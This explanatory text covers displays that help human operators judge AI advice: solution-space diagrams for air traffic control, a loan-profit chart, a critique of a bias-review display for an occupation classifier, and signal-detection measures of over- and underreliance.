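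Researchers at Delft University of Technology have applied these ideas to air traffic control. In the version described here, controllers have to keep aircraft at the same altitude at least 5 nautical miles apart. Conventional software predicts how close two aircraft will come, raises an alarm if the distance is too small and may recommend a manoeuvre. The controller sees the alarm and any recommendation but not the reasoning that connects them. The Delft group's solution space diagram instead shows which combinations of speed and heading would keep a selected aircraft clear of the others.

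The construction takes four steps. Call the selected aircraft A and the other aircraft B, and suppose that they are 40 nautical miles apart.

1. Treat B as if it stood still. A then moves with the relative velocity, which is A's velocity minus B's.
2. Draw a circle with a radius of 5 miles around B, and draw the two lines from A that just touch it. Each makes an angle of arcsin(5/40), or about 7.2 degrees, with the line from A to B. Any relative velocity between the two lines takes A into the circle, so it leads to a conflict.
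3. Shift this wedge by B's velocity. Controllers give instructions in actual speeds and headings, and after the shift they can compare A's actual velocity with the wedge directly.
4. Add two rings for A's lowest and highest speeds. Whatever lies between the rings and outside every wedge is the solution space.

Suppose that A is flying north at 450 knots and that B, 40 miles to the north-east, is flying west at the same speed. They will collide in just under four minutes. On the diagram, A's velocity is an arrow whose tip lies in the middle of the wedge. At 450 knots, the wedge covers every heading within 14.4 degrees of north. That range is twice the wedge's angle because, when the speeds are equal, each degree A turns rotates the relative velocity by only half a degree. A turn of 20 degrees to the right would take A safely behind B. Slowing to below about 350 knots would also work, but not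 if A's minimum speed, shown by the inner ring, is 380 knots.

The diagram is configural, meaning that a controller can see the free space as a whole and read facts about B from its wedge. The tip marks B's velocity, the width shows how near B is, and the rate at which the wedge widens shows how quickly the two aircraft are closing.

Van Paassen and colleagues needed several attempts to develop this drawing. Avoiding other traffic depends on relative velocity, while reaching a destination depends on actual velocity, and pilots rarely think in relative terms. The shift in step 3 solved the problem by letting one arrow show both. The group later learned that roboticists had developed similar constructions, and that a naval instrument from 1892 used related principles to plan ships' manoeuvres.

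The diagram's position on the screen also mattered. In early designs it sat beside the traffic map, and participants sometimes lost track of which aircraft they had selected. Laying it over the selected aircraft on the map proved more convenient, as the proximity compatibility principle would predict. The diagram covers the next few minutes, and for longer plans the group developed a separate display that shows where a controller can place an intermediate waypoint without making the aircraft late.

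### Putting the AI's advice on the diagram

When an AI recommends a new speed and heading, the same diagram can show the recommendation as a second arrow. If the arrow's tip falls inside a wedge, the controller can reject the advice. If the tip is in free space, the controller can see how far the advice would take the aircraft from its route and whether another free heading would be better.

This check depends on the accuracy of the position data. Suppose B could be up to 2 miles from its reported position. To be sure of 5 miles of separation, A has to stay 7 miles from the reported position, so the angle grows to arcsin(7/40), or about 10.1 degrees. The advised 20-degree right turn was clear of the narrower wedge but falls just inside the wider one. The display could draw the added margin in a paler shade so controllers can tell a certain conflict from a possible one.

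A 2-mile margin does not protect against a much larger error. In *Ecological Interface Design: Sensor Failures in Air Traffic Control Decision-Making*, Bijsterbosch (2015) drew the traffic map from radar but the diagram from positions that aircraft broadcast themselves. Earlier field studies had found errors of up to 7.5 nautical miles in these broadcasts. If B's broadcast position is 7.5 miles behind its true position, the diagram for the example above changes as follows.

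| Position data for B | Angle on each side of the wedge's centre | Headings that appear blocked at 450 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7.2° | 14.4° left to 14.4° right |
| Uncertain by 2 miles | 10.1° | 20.2° left to 20.2° right |
| Broadcast 7.5 miles behind | 6.3° | 0.8° right to 25.9° right |

With the faulty broadcast, the predicted gap between the aircraft is 5.3 miles, so flying straight on looks safe. An AI using the same broadcast would also calculate that A can hold its course. The arrow would lie in free space and the advice would seem sound, although the two aircraft are about to collide.

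The radar map still shows B in the right place, so the controller can use it to find the fault. In Bijsterbosch's display, moving the mouse over an aircraft on the map highlights its wedge, and clicking on a wedge highlights the aircraft that causes it. The centre of B's wedge should run parallel to the line from A to B, but here it points about 7 degrees to the right of B's radar symbol. B's broadcast position doesn't match its radar position, so the controller has reason to reject the advice and to distrust every other result that depends on B's broadcasts.

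These highlights show the means–ends links of the abstraction hierarchy on the screen. The controller traces a blocked region of speeds and headings down to the aircraft that blocks it, and then to the sensor that reported that aircraft's position. In Bijsterbosch's trial, participants with the highlights were better at detecting failures but took longer to respond to advice.

The comparison with radar works less well in some positions. If B were flying straight towards A, a lag of 7.5 miles would leave the direction of the wedge unchanged and narrow it only from 7.2 to 6.0 degrees on each side. A controller would be unlikely to notice such a small difference by eye. Bijsterbosch also found that errors are harder to see when aircraft are far apart, and therefore tested advice only about aircraft within 50 miles of each other. Software should therefore compare the two positions as well and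 raise an alert when they differ.

### Drawing a lending limit

A loan has no position or heading, so the designer has to choose what the axes mean. Van Paassen and colleagues found this choice difficult even for aircraft. The limits on speed and altitude are complicated curves, but they become simpler when the axes show energy, because kinetic and potential energy add up to a total. The throttle changes the total, and the control column divides it between speed and height. The researchers advise looking for coordinates in which the constraints become simple, recognisable shapes.

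For a loan, the chance of default can go on the horizontal axis and the expected profit in dollars on the vertical axis. With the terms used earlier for a $10,000 loan, the relation is

expected profit = 1,200 − 7,200p

where p is the probability of default. This is a straight line that crosses zero at the break-even limit of 16.7%. The applicant with a 25% default score is a point on the line, $600 below zero. A thicker stretch of the line can show the model's error band, which here lies on both sides of the limit.

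The officer's options move the line in different ways. A guarantor makes it less steep but leaves the left-hand end in place, because a guarantee doesn't matter if the borrower is certain to repay. The line then crosses zero at 37.5%, and the applicant's point rises to $400 above zero. A smaller loan rotates the line about the break-even point. A higher interest rate lifts the left-hand end, but the higher instalments may also move the applicant's point to the right. An officer could drag a control for each option and see the result before offering anything.

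This display follows all three principles. The officer acts on it directly, a point below zero always means an expected loss, and the display shows the links from a guarantor to the bank's profit. No one has tested it with loan officers, and Sanderson and colleagues' results are a reason to test it before relying on it.

Feature attributions are harder to fit in. They add up in log-odds, but the horizontal axis uses percentages, and a contribution of 0.5 raises a 10% risk to 15.5% but a 25% risk to 35.5%. Equal contributions would have different lengths if drawn end to end along the axis, so they need a separate strip with its own scale. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* describes a comparable medical display, which uses published models of cardiovascular risk as its background and shows doctors a patient's total risk and how much blood pressure, cholesterol and other values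 each contribute.

Some lending constraints have no equation. Bennett and Flach (2013), in *Configural and Pictorial Displays*, recommend configural displays for domains governed by laws, such as process control. For domains that depend mainly on people's intentions, such as mobile phones, they recommend icons that draw on what users already know. Lending has features of both. Profit follows from arithmetic, so a line suits it. The bank chose its ceiling on high-risk loans, so the ceiling could be a dashed line labelled with the name of the person who may waive it. The duty to treat borrowers fairly is better shown as a written question or a warning, because a line would suggest that unfairness begins at a measurable point.

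### How these displays go wrong

Clutter is the most visible problem. Each nearby aircraft adds a wedge, and in heavy traffic the wedges overlap until controllers can't tell which aircraft causes which wedge. In a test, controllers then decide more slowly and make mistakes in matching wedges to aircraft. Highlighting and colour help. Bijsterbosch's simulator showed a conflict in grey if it was more than three minutes away, orange if it was between 90 seconds and three minutes away, and red if it was nearer. The shapes themselves can also be a problem. Van Paassen and colleagues found one of their drawings too complicated to use, so they kept the task and the method but needed a different view of the same constraints.

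A display can also draw a limit more sharply than the facts allow. The first Delft displays for pilots were designed as if an aircraft could turn instantly, so a pilot who chose a heading just outside a wedge could be inside it by the end of the turn. Later versions adjusted the wedge to allow for a normal turn. This fault shows up as a run of decisions that looked acceptable on the screen but later broke the limit. In lending, it would appear as losses on loans that the bank had approved just below the break-even point. Wider margins reduce the risk, but they leave less free space, and a controller who sees no permitted heading may start to ignore the display.

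Missing constraints are harder to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The solution space diagram shows other aircraft but not storms, so a heading that looks free may lead into a storm. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who gave people diagrams of possible faults with some categories removed. People tended to overlook what was missing, and technical experts did so as much as novices. Telling participants to think about causes outside the diagram reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so a note listing what a display omits would help but won't be enough. Staff who keep overriding advice that the display shows as acceptable may know about a limit that the analysts left out, and the bank or control centre should ask them why.

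Operators may also steer towards the edge of the permitted region, since the display shows them exactly where it is. Their recorded decisions would then cluster just inside the limit. *Risk Perception in Ecological Information Systems* (2014) attributes this behaviour to displays that show physical limits but omit intentional constraints, such as rules and procedures. In its experiment, 16 professional pilots used a display that helped them avoid terrain. When the display also showed an intentional constraint, they stayed further from the ground and understood the task better. A bank could similarly draw the minimum profit it expects on a loan as a second line above zero. However, one experiment with pilots is weak evidence that this would work, and some people may simply steer towards the new line.

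The most dangerous fault is a display that shares a faulty sensor with the automation, as in the Boeing 737 MAX example. If the traffic map had also used B's broadcasts, the wedge and the symbol would both have been wrong, and the controller would probably have taken their agreement as confirmation. A loan officer could catch an outdated income record if the display showed it beside a recent payslip.

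## A worked case: reviewing an occupation classifier for bias

In a 2025 master's thesis, Obolonkova took a machine-learning system through most of the steps described so far, from a trained model to a work model and then a display. The system labels each short biography with one of 28 occupations. A job-search platform could use these labels to decide whom to recommend to recruiters. The intended operator is a human-resources specialist who reviews the labels for gender bias.

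### The classifier

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected the biographies for *Bias in Bios* (2019). They took nearly 400,000 from the web that stated the person's occupation in the first sentence, removed that sentence, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They inferred gender from pronouns. Their simplest classifier, which used only the words that appeared, recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a list even more male than the profession. Deleting names and pronouns narrowed the gaps between men and women but didn't close them.

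Obolonkova trained BERT, a widely used language model, on 10,000 of these biographies and tested it on another 10,000. The model chose the right occupation 81% of the time overall, 82% for women and 81% for men. There are large gaps between women and men within occupations, as the table shows for ten of the 28. Recall for nurses, for example, is the share of nurses whom the model labels as nurses. F1, the thesis's main measure of accuracy within an occupation, combines recall with precision, the share of people labelled as nurses who are nurses.

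| Occupation | Women / men in test set | F1, women | F1, men | Recall, women | Recall, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 44 / 88 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Dietitian | 97 / 6 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Model | 166 / 36 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Nurse | 418 / 41 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Paralegal | 39 / 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pastor | 19 / 57 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
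| Physician | 531 / 532 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Rapper | 6 / 31 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Surgeon | 47 / 311 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Teacher | 261 / 164 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

### From biographies up to transparency

Nobody can check thousands of labels one at a time, so the specialist needs a summary that leads to the cases worth reading. Obolonkova used an abstraction hierarchy to organise it, with one branch for fairness and one for explainability. In outline:

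| Level | Fairness branch | Explainability branch |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Transparency of the AI system | Transparency of the AI system |
| Values and priority measures | Fairness | Explainability |
| Purpose-related functions | Balance between groups; parity of results | Reasoning |
| Object-related processes | Ratio of men to women; accuracy gap | Contrast calculation; check of each word's importance |
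| Physical objects | Biographies, occupation labels, counts by gender | Words that count for and against a label |

A specialist who suspects bias against male nurses can start at fairness, go down to the accuracy gap for nurses, and then open the biographies of the 41 men. The specialist can then follow the explainability branch to the words that led the model to give one of these men a different label. The hierarchy shows that designers can use means–ends links to connect a learned model's outputs to stated priorities.

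The priorities are open to question because they belong to the AI pipeline. Recruitment has its own purposes, such as filling posts with capable people and giving applicants fair access to jobs. A hierarchy of recruitment would include the share of women among the candidates a recruiter sees. In Obolonkova's test data, women are 13% of the surgeons. Based on the recall figures, the model correctly identified about 26 women and 233 men as surgeons, so women are 10% of the surgeons it found. That drop shows how the model's errors affect access to jobs, whereas the specialist would have to work out this effect if given only an F1 gap of 0.22.

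### The map of occupations

The main screen is a map on which each occupation is a point. Obolonkova adapted it from Risk Mapper, a configural display that earlier researchers used for financial risk. The horizontal position shows the ratio of men to women in the data, and the height shows the gap between the F1 scores for men and women. Dashed lines mark the most imbalance allowed by the organisation or the law on each axis. Occupations with similar numbers of men and women and similar F1 scores for both fall inside a safe region. The colour and shape of the other points show which limits they exceed.

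The map links model signals to constraints and puts the two quantities that the specialist has to combine in one place. But Obolonkova leaves user experiments to future work, so nobody knows whether specialists find biased occupations more reliably with the map than with a plain table. Some of the map's definitions also need fixing before such an experiment would be worth running.

**Limits on the ratio.** The thesis counts an occupation as balanced if

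1 − t ≤ men / women ≤ 1 + t

where t is a tolerance that the organisation chooses. Suppose t is 0.5. The test set has 88 male and 44 female accountants, a ratio of 2, so accountants fall outside the limits. If the numbers were the other way round, the ratio would be 0.5 and the occupation would count as balanced. Larger tolerances make this worse. An organisation that accepted up to three men for every woman would set t to 2, which puts the lower limit at −1. No ratio can be negative, so the map would never warn about an occupation made up almost entirely of women.

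A logarithmic scale solves the problem. The natural logarithms of 2 and 1/2 are 0.69 and −0.69, so the two cases lie at equal distances from the centre. The rule then becomes

1/k ≤ men / women ≤ k

where k is the largest ratio that the organisation accepts in either direction. The thesis does describe the horizontal axis as logarithmic at one point, but its formula sets the limits on the raw ratio.

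The thesis defines the map's vertical axis as one group's accuracy divided by the other's, but plots the absolute difference in F1. Pastors and rappers both have a gap of 0.23, and men outnumber women in both occupations, so their points sit at the same height on the same side of the map. But the model does worse for female pastors than for male pastors, and better for female rappers than for male rappers. A signed difference would put one point above the centre line and the other below it. The map should also mark small groups, because the perfect score for female rappers comes from only six biographies.

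The model did not recognise any of the 45 paralegals in the test set. Its F1 score is zero for both women and men, so the gap is zero and the map shows perfect parity. That parity does not help a paralegal who gets no suitable recommendations, so the display needs a minimum accuracy as well as a maximum gap.

**Choice of measure.** The F1 gap between male and female nurses is only 0.07, but the model misses 37% of the men and 13% of the women. F1 hides most of this difference because precision, the share of the model's nurse labels that are correct, is higher for men (96%) than for women (79%). Recall matters most to a nurse who hopes recruiters will find him. De-Arteaga and colleagues measure bias by the gap in recall, and *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) also uses a recall-based measure on the same biographies. A recruiter who receives too many unsuitable candidates might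 care more about precision. The choice of which measure to draw should be based on the work model, since it depends on whom an error harms.

### The contrast score

A second screen covers one prediction at a time. It shows the biography beside a vertical scale that runs from red through amber to green, with a pointer marking the quality of the model's reasoning. A side panel sorts sentences into the same three bands, and selecting a sentence highlights it in the biography. The specialist can read the strongest evidence first and then the weaker parts.

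The pointer and the bands depend on a measure that Obolonkova calls explanation contrastivity. It draws on the idea that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. The calculation starts with SHAP values, which give each word's contribution to the predicted occupation. P is the sum of the positive contributions, and N is the sum of the negative ones with the minus signs removed. The score is

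P / (1 + N) if P is larger than N, and otherwise N / (1 + P).

The thesis's code listing performs the same calculation, so the problems below are in the definition, not the code. The thesis first describes a score of 1 as perfect balance between the two kinds of evidence and a score near 0 as maximum imbalance. It then reads scores from 0.8 to 1.0, where most predictions fall, as a sign that the model clearly distinguishes the chosen occupation from the others, but evenly balanced evidence would mean nearly the opposite. A few invented cases show that the formula fits neither description. The last column gives a simpler alternative, the share of the evidence that supports the label.

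| P | N | Evidence for the label | Contrast score | P / (P + N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Nearly all in favour | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 5 | Evenly split | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Nearly all against | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.2 | Nearly all in favour | 3.33 | 0.95 |

The first three cases would put the pointer in almost the same place, although a reviewer should treat them very differently. The fourth exceeds the scale's intended maximum of 1.

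How often these cases occur depends on the units. SHAP's tutorial *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* recommends converting probabilities to log-odds, but SHAP's wrapper for language models uses probabilities by default, according to its reference page. The thesis's printed example also suggests probabilities, since its largest value is only 0.13.

With probabilities, the score can't exceed 1, and an even split with sums as large as 5 is unlikely. The score still has a fault, which is easier to see after rewriting the formula. Let D = P − N, the amount by which the words raise the probability of the label above its starting value. When P is larger than N,

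contrast = 1 − (1 − D) / (1 + N)

The score therefore rises with D, which mostly reflects the model's confidence. It also rises with N, so if two predictions have the same D, the one with more evidence against it scores higher. For example, a prediction with P = 0.8 and N = 0 scores 0.80, and so does one with P = 1.2 and N = 0.5, even though the second has less net support and considerable evidence against it.

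The printed example, the biography of an economist whom the model labelled a professor, shows the opposite error. The ten largest positive contributions come from words and punctuation, including "Professor" and "economics", and the only negative one listed is tiny and comes from the word "and". Together they give a score of 0.40, although almost all the listed evidence is positive. Words outside the list would change this figure, but the thesis treats any score below 0.7 as low or moderate.

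The alternative in the table avoids these errors, but it doesn't measure the amount of evidence. A single word with a contribution of 0.01 and nothing against it would produce a score of 1. The display would therefore need to show the predicted probability next to the score.

Neither measure identifies the occupation that the model rejected. Winikoff's *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* gives contrastive questions the form "why did you do X instead of F?", and the answer depends on F. If the model labels a physician as a surgeon, the specialist wants to know why it scored surgeon above physician. The specialist can find out by subtracting each word's contribution to the physician score from its contribution to the surgeon score. Suppose "hospital" adds 0.6 to both scores, while "transplants" adds 0.9 to the surgeon score and 0.2 to the physician score. The differences are 0 and 0.7,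 so "transplants" helps explain the choice and "hospital" doesn't.

The designer also has to choose which alternative to compare with the model's choice. The model's second choice is an obvious candidate. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) instead uses the choice a person would probably have made. This comparison may suit a specialist who already has an occupation in mind.

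### What the score found

To test whether the contrast score reveals bias, Obolonkova compared its average for women and men within each occupation. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level for six occupations: models, nurses, pastors, physicians, rappers and teachers. A table in the thesis also marks the difference for surgeons as significant, but its p-value of 0.085 is above the 0.05 threshold.

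Testing 28 occupations at the 5% level would produce one or two false alarms on average even if no real differences existed. A common, rather strict correction divides the limit by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0018. Only models, physicians and teachers have p-values below that limit.

The thesis reports that the score correctly identified 66.7% of the occupations with an accuracy bias. It doesn't show the calculation, and its tables don't obviously support the figure. They list eight occupations with a large F1 gap: accountants, dietitians, DJs, models, pastors, rappers, surgeons and teachers. The contrast score differs significantly for four of the eight, or 50%. Leaving out dietitians and DJs, whose samples the thesis describes as very small, would give four out of six, or 66.7%. But the sample has only six female rappers, so it's unclear why that occupation would stay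 in.

The results for physicians raise a similar problem. The thesis treats their significant difference as a probable false alarm because the model seems about equally accurate for both groups. But its own tables give F1 scores of 0.88 for women and 0.80 for men, a gap of 0.08, and elsewhere the thesis uses 0.07 as the threshold for a meaningful difference. With that threshold, all six significant occupations have a meaningful gap, but so do six others that the score misses. The score's apparent success rate depends heavily on which threshold the analyst chooses.

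The direction of the differences is less encouraging. If the score measured how well the model reasons, the group with the lower accuracy should usually have the lower score. The table of test results doesn't show which group a positive sign favours, but the pattern is inconsistent either way. The score and F1 favour the same group in four of the six occupations on one reading, and in only two on the other. A specialist could treat a significant difference as a reason to look more closely, but couldn't use it to decide which group the model treats worse.

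Obolonkova recognised that significance tests can miss real problems in small groups and added a rule for borderline cases. An occupation qualifies if its p-value is above 0.05, its F1 gap is at least 0.07, and its support ratio meets one of three conditions:

- between 0.33 and 3
- 3 or more
- 0.33 or less

Every possible ratio meets one of these, so the third part of the rule has no effect. The rule selects accountants, dietitians, DJs, interior designers, surgeons and yoga teachers. If the rule was meant to find occupations with a strong gender imbalance, it should require the larger group to be at least three times the size of the smaller one. That would exclude accountants, whose ratio is 2. The rule may instead have been meant to include every ratio, in which case the third part only makes it look more selective than it is.

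### A gap that may come from the explanation method

Even a well-defined score could differ between women and men for reasons unrelated to how the classifier makes its predictions. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested SHAP and five other attribution methods on five language models, measuring how faithful and complex the explanations were and how much they changed after small edits to the text. Of 5,040 combinations of data, model, method, measure and random seed, 72.4% showed a significant difference between male and female texts.

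Biased training data did not fully explain this. Dhaini and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, and more than 80% of the runs still showed significant differences. The task was to identify gender, so gender necessarily affected the predictions. Differences were less common in data where gender mattered less, and they may also be smaller when the task is to classify occupations.

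A bank or recruiter can partly separate the two causes by swapping the gendered words in each biography and rerunning the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this with their classifiers and found that between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions changed, depending on the classifier. The same test would help with the contrast score, because Obolonkova's comparison uses different people, whose biographies may differ in length and content as well as gender. If the swap changes the explanation but leaves the predicted probabilities almost the same, the explanation method is the more likely cause.

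### Testing an indicator before drawing it

A specialist who sees a green pointer has little reason to add up SHAP values, and the colour gives no hint that evenly split evidence could have produced it. Designers should therefore test the formula on simple cases before they choose a shape or colour for it. For Obolonkova's display, six tests would have exposed most of the faults:

1. **Clear cases.** Enter evidence entirely in favour of a label, evenly split and entirely against it. The indicator should rank them in that order and stay on its scale.
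2. **Swapped groups.** Exchange the figures for women and men. Each point should move to the mirror-image position on the map.
3. **Total failure.** Set the accuracy to zero for both groups. The display should show a warning.
4. **Redundant conditions.** Remove each part of a rule in turn. If the selection never changes on a wide range of invented cases, that part has no effect.
5. **Recalculated results.** Work out the headline figures again from the underlying tables. This would have raised the question about the 66.7%. It would also have caught a table in the thesis that gives male surgeons an F1 score of 0.22, which is actually the gap between the groups.
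6. **A simpler rival.** Check whether the predicted probability alone picks out the same occupations. If it does, the new indicator takes up space on the screen without adding information.

These tests take very little time and don't require operators. The designer should repeat them on the finished screen, since someone can still draw a correct formula with the wrong limits or without its sign.

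## Measuring whether operators rely on the AI appropriately

A display can have correct formulas and clear graphics and still leave operators no better at spotting bad advice. To find out whether the display helps, designers have to give operators advice that is sometimes wrong and record how they respond.

### Setting up the test

The cases and participants should come from the real job. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices and seven simulated the AI. A bank could instead give its own loan officers 100 past applications covering all its main types of loan. For each application, the officer chooses between two options, such as granting the loan on the proposed terms or declining it.

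The test team needs to know the right answer to each case, and the loan's later history doesn't supply it. A loan with a 5% risk of default can be a good decision even if the borrower defaults. Experienced staff can instead agree on an answer from the complete file, or the team can take a sound recommendation and introduce a fault that makes it wrong. The faults should be of several known kinds:

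- an income record that is out of date, although the file contains a recent payslip
- an objective that leaves out one of the bank's duties
- a risk estimate that is too low but breaks no limit
- a wrong recommendation with a persuasive reason

A constraint display should help with some of these faults but not with the low risk estimate, so the team should report results for each kind of fault as well as the total. To measure underreliance, the test also needs sound recommendations that look odd, such as the five-year loan for an applicant who asked for three years. Of the 22 studies, 13 measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance.

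The order of the errors matters too. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to judge the fat content of 24 plates of food with help from a simulated AI. The AI erred at positions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23 for every participant, while the food at each position varied, so that no group would see more early errors than another by chance.

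Officers should record a decision before they see the AI's advice and a final one afterwards. Otherwise, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can tell whether a person who agrees with the AI relied on it or would have reached the same answer anyway. But asking for a first judgement may improve decisions. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to decide before seeing the system's recommendation. If the bank's normal screen shows the advice immediately, officers may do better in the test than at work. Comparing them with a second group that sees the advice from the start would show how large this effect is.

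### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

Suppose officers make 100 of these decisions and the AI's advice is right in 80 of them. Because there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. The table shows invented results for three displays.

| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80% | 0.8 |
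| B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 84% | 1.5 |
| C | 60 of 80 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 65% | 0 |

With display A, officers accept nearly everything and do no better than the AI would alone. With display B, they reject four more right recommendations than with A but catch eight more wrong ones. Compared with A, display C lowers reliance from 92 recommendations followed to 75, and overreliance from 16 cases to 15. But officers using C reject a quarter of both the right and the wrong recommendations, so they are no more likely to reject a recommendation when it is wrong.

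The last column measures this ability to tell right advice from wrong. It comes from signal detection theory, which studies how well people separate a signal from noise:

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50% gives 0, 90% gives 1.28 and 40% gives −0.25, so d′ for display B is 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.5. A d′ of zero means officers can't tell right advice from wrong at all.

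The theory has a separate measure, the criterion, for an operator's general readiness to accept advice. It is minus half the sum of the same two z values. Suppose a warning makes display A's officers more cautious but no better at spotting errors. If they now follow only 60 right recommendations, they will follow about nine wrong ones. Their d′ is still 0.8 and correct decisions have fallen from 80% to 71%, but a study that reported only overreliance would present the warning as a success because overreliance has nearly halved.

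An overall score can also hide a failure to catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but participants overruled wrong advice no more often than before.

Caution can still be worthwhile if following wrong advice is expensive. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for the best threshold for rejecting advice. When four in five recommendations are right and following wrong advice costs the same as rejecting right advice, officers should reject a recommendation only if the evidence they see is more than four times as likely when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. If following wrong advice costs ten times as much, the threshold falls from 4 to 0.4. Display A then costs 164 units, where one unit is the cost of rejecting a right recommendation. Caution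 lowers that to 110, while the better discrimination officers achieve with display B lowers it to 88.

Small tests often produce shares of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the count and one case to the total. If operators followed none of 20 wrong recommendations, the corrected share is 0.5 out of 21, or 2.4%.

Readers also need to check what d′ measures in each published result. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used it to measure how well people did the task itself, which was judging whether a set of words contained a theme, rather than how well they judged the quality of the advice. They found that recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required, but accuracy stayed about the same.

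### What the first judgement adds

Suppose that officers using displays A and B are right 70% of the time before they see any advice, both in cases the AI gets right and in cases it gets wrong. They then disagree with the AI in 38 cases. The AI is right in 24 of these, and the officers are right in the other 14. If the officers keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with them, the earlier results imply the following.

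| Measure | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI when it was right | 20 of 24 (83%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | 4 of 14 (29%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Switched to the AI in any disagreement | 30 of 38 (79%) | 18 of 38 (47%) |
| Correct after a disagreement | 24 of 38 (63%) | 28 of 38 (74%) |

Researchers call the first measure relative AI reliance and the second relative self-reliance. A good display should score well on both. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the third, the switch fraction, measures how much people rely on the AI but not whether they should. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the fourth, which it calls accuracy with initial disagreement.

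*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) also describes an odds ratio for automation bias. It compares the odds that a person gives up a right answer because of the AI's advice with the odds that the person resists wrong advice. The ratio is (10/90) / (4/96), or about 2.7, for display A and about 0.15 for display B. Values above 1 mean that people follow wrong advice more often than they resist it.

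These measures correct for a weakness in d′. An officer who ignored the AI and was right only 70% of the time would still agree with 56 of its 80 right recommendations and six of its 20 wrong ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.0, which is higher than display A's. The officer's relative AI reliance would be zero, which shows that the advice had no influence.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) splits the remaining mistakes into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the example, an officer who always picked the better answer would get 94 decisions right, because both the officer and the AI are wrong in the other six.

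Display A's officers follow the AI in 30 of the 38 disagreements. Someone who followed it equally often but chose the best cases for doing so would get 88 decisions right. The officers therefore lose six correct decisions by relying on the AI too much and another eight by relying on it in the wrong cases. Display B's officers follow the AI in 18 disagreements, so they could also get at most 88 decisions right. They lose six by relying on it too little and four by choosing the wrong cases.

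Guo and colleagues suggest different remedies for the two losses. People who misjudge the AI's accuracy may need to see its past results, while people who know its accuracy but choose badly may need a better display or more reason to think carefully. The benchmark of 94 is right only if the file contains enough information to settle every disagreement. Otherwise it should be lower, because a better display can't supply missing evidence.

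Guo and colleagues also object to counting every wrongly accepted recommendation equally. Accepting advice that was almost as likely to be right as the officer's own answer is a much smaller mistake than accepting advice that was far less likely to be right. The bank can account for this by weighting each decision by the expected profit or loss.

### Why questionnaires and proxy tasks mislead

Asking officers whether they trust the AI is a poor substitute for this test, though it is much easier. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, so the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation.

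Choosing a display by questionnaire can also lead a team to pick one that is worse at exposing the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for an AI's judgements about the fat content of food. One showed similar plates of food, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants noticed the AI's errors more often with the similar plates, but they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists.

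People may give high ratings because an explanation makes them feel they understand more than they do. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) found signs of this with explanations by analogy and conversational explanations, and concluded that it can lead to overreliance.

A proxy task replaces the real decision with an easier question, usually what the AI will decide. When Buçinca and colleagues gave people this task, participants trusted and preferred the similar plates, the reverse of their preference when making the real decision. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict what it will decide, but they can skip the explanation when making a real decision. An officer could also learn to predict a scoring model perfectly, including its mistakes, and still accept every mistake.

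Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why officers behaved as they did. They should come after a block of decisions, because asking about trust might change how people rely on the AI. Schrills (2025) examines this possibility in *Integrating Humans and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Tasks*.

### Trust changes over time

A single session measures how people rely on an AI that is new to them. Operators at work will see it succeed and fail over months, and their trust and behaviour may not change together. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies, one of which introduced explicit AI errors. In that study, people's trust ratings fell after the errors, but their reliance fell less, so the ratings alone would have overstated how much people adjusted.

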